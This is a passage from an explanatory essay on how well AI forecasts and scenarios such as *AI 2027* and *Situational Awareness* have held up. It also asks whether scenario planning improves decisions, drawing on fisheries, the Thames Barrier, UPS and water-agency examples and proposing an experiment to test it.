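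How accurate a forecast looks can depend on which version of it is checked. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace implied by a central version of the group's model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

The group was grading its own work, but an outsider graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

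A planner should be careful about using such grades to set a date. In February, the AI Futures Project calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, it again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

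### Why an accurate scenario can still lead to a bad plan

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic fisheries examples to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse results. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model predicts next year's fish stock to within 3% in ordinary years but leaves out the possibility that heavy fishing makes the stock collapse. Another is usually wrong by 10% but includes that possibility. The first model is more accurate every year the stock stays healthy, so a manager who trusts it for that reason may keep raising the catch until the stock collapses.

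A scenario can be right about most things and wrong about the one a plan depends on. The Thames planners were about right on sea-level rise, but the Barrier may be wearing out early. In *AI 2027*, how far ahead the leading company is may matter more than how fast AI advances. A company nine months ahead could stop to examine a system that seems untrustworthy, but with a one-month lead it probably couldn't stop for long without losing that lead. A plan that relied on the leader's caution could therefore fail even if every date in the scenario were correct.

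The clearest forecasting error in *Situational Awareness* is also of this kind. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade, and they didn't. If freely available models stay close to the best ones, protecting the leading companies' secrets will achieve less than he assumed.

A scenario can also be useful without being accurate. The AI Futures Project's writers recognised the need for verification technology while working on an unlikely scenario.

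The same gap affects planners who weigh futures by probability. Researchers can score their forecasts, as Todd did, but not yet their estimates of how much good each plan would do.

### Decisions that a scenario may have changed

It is easier to find people who noticed a scenario than people who made a better decision because of one. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a clear case of a scenario influencing a business decision. Managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios while working on strategy. One, about a deregulated and globalised market very different from that of 2001, led them to invest in retail shops. They had looked at several futures but acted largely on one, and the scenario's influence does not show whether that was wise.

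For AI, the examples are weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021, that OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later, and that the scenario held up well over the next four years. The scenario may have helped him get the job, but his hiring doesn't show that OpenAI adopted any policy because of it. In 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but nobody can say whether it affected his decisions without knowing what he would have done otherwise. The clearest example is still the AI Futures Project's own change of priorities over verification technology.

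### Why better evidence will take a long time

Suppose DMDU methods halved the chance that a water agency runs short of water within ten years, from 30% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this very large benefit at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 120 agencies that used the methods and 120 that did not for ten years. In practice they would need more agencies, since one drought can affect many neighbouring agencies at once. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found roughly seven real applications of the methods in a decade of publications.

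The researchers would also have to choose at random which agencies use the methods, because agencies that pay for a DMDU study are probably richer or more worried about the future than others, and might have done better anyway.

A single outcome can also mislead people about whether a decision was good. If an agency builds extra water storage and the next decade is wet, the money will look wasted and an agency that built nothing will look wise, although the storage may have been sensible insurance. The problem is worse for AI, because people can't wait for many catastrophes before judging which decisions were good.

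Researchers can study decisions much sooner than outcomes. For example, they could give several groups of officials the same budget and facts about AI. One group would also read a single detailed scenario, another would read several short ones, and a third would receive probabilities. A separate panel would judge the groups' plans against futures that no group had seen. RAND already runs AGI exercises with suitable participants, so this could be fairly cheap. The panel would still have to rely on its own opinions about which policies work, but the study would have comparison groups and could be finished within a year.
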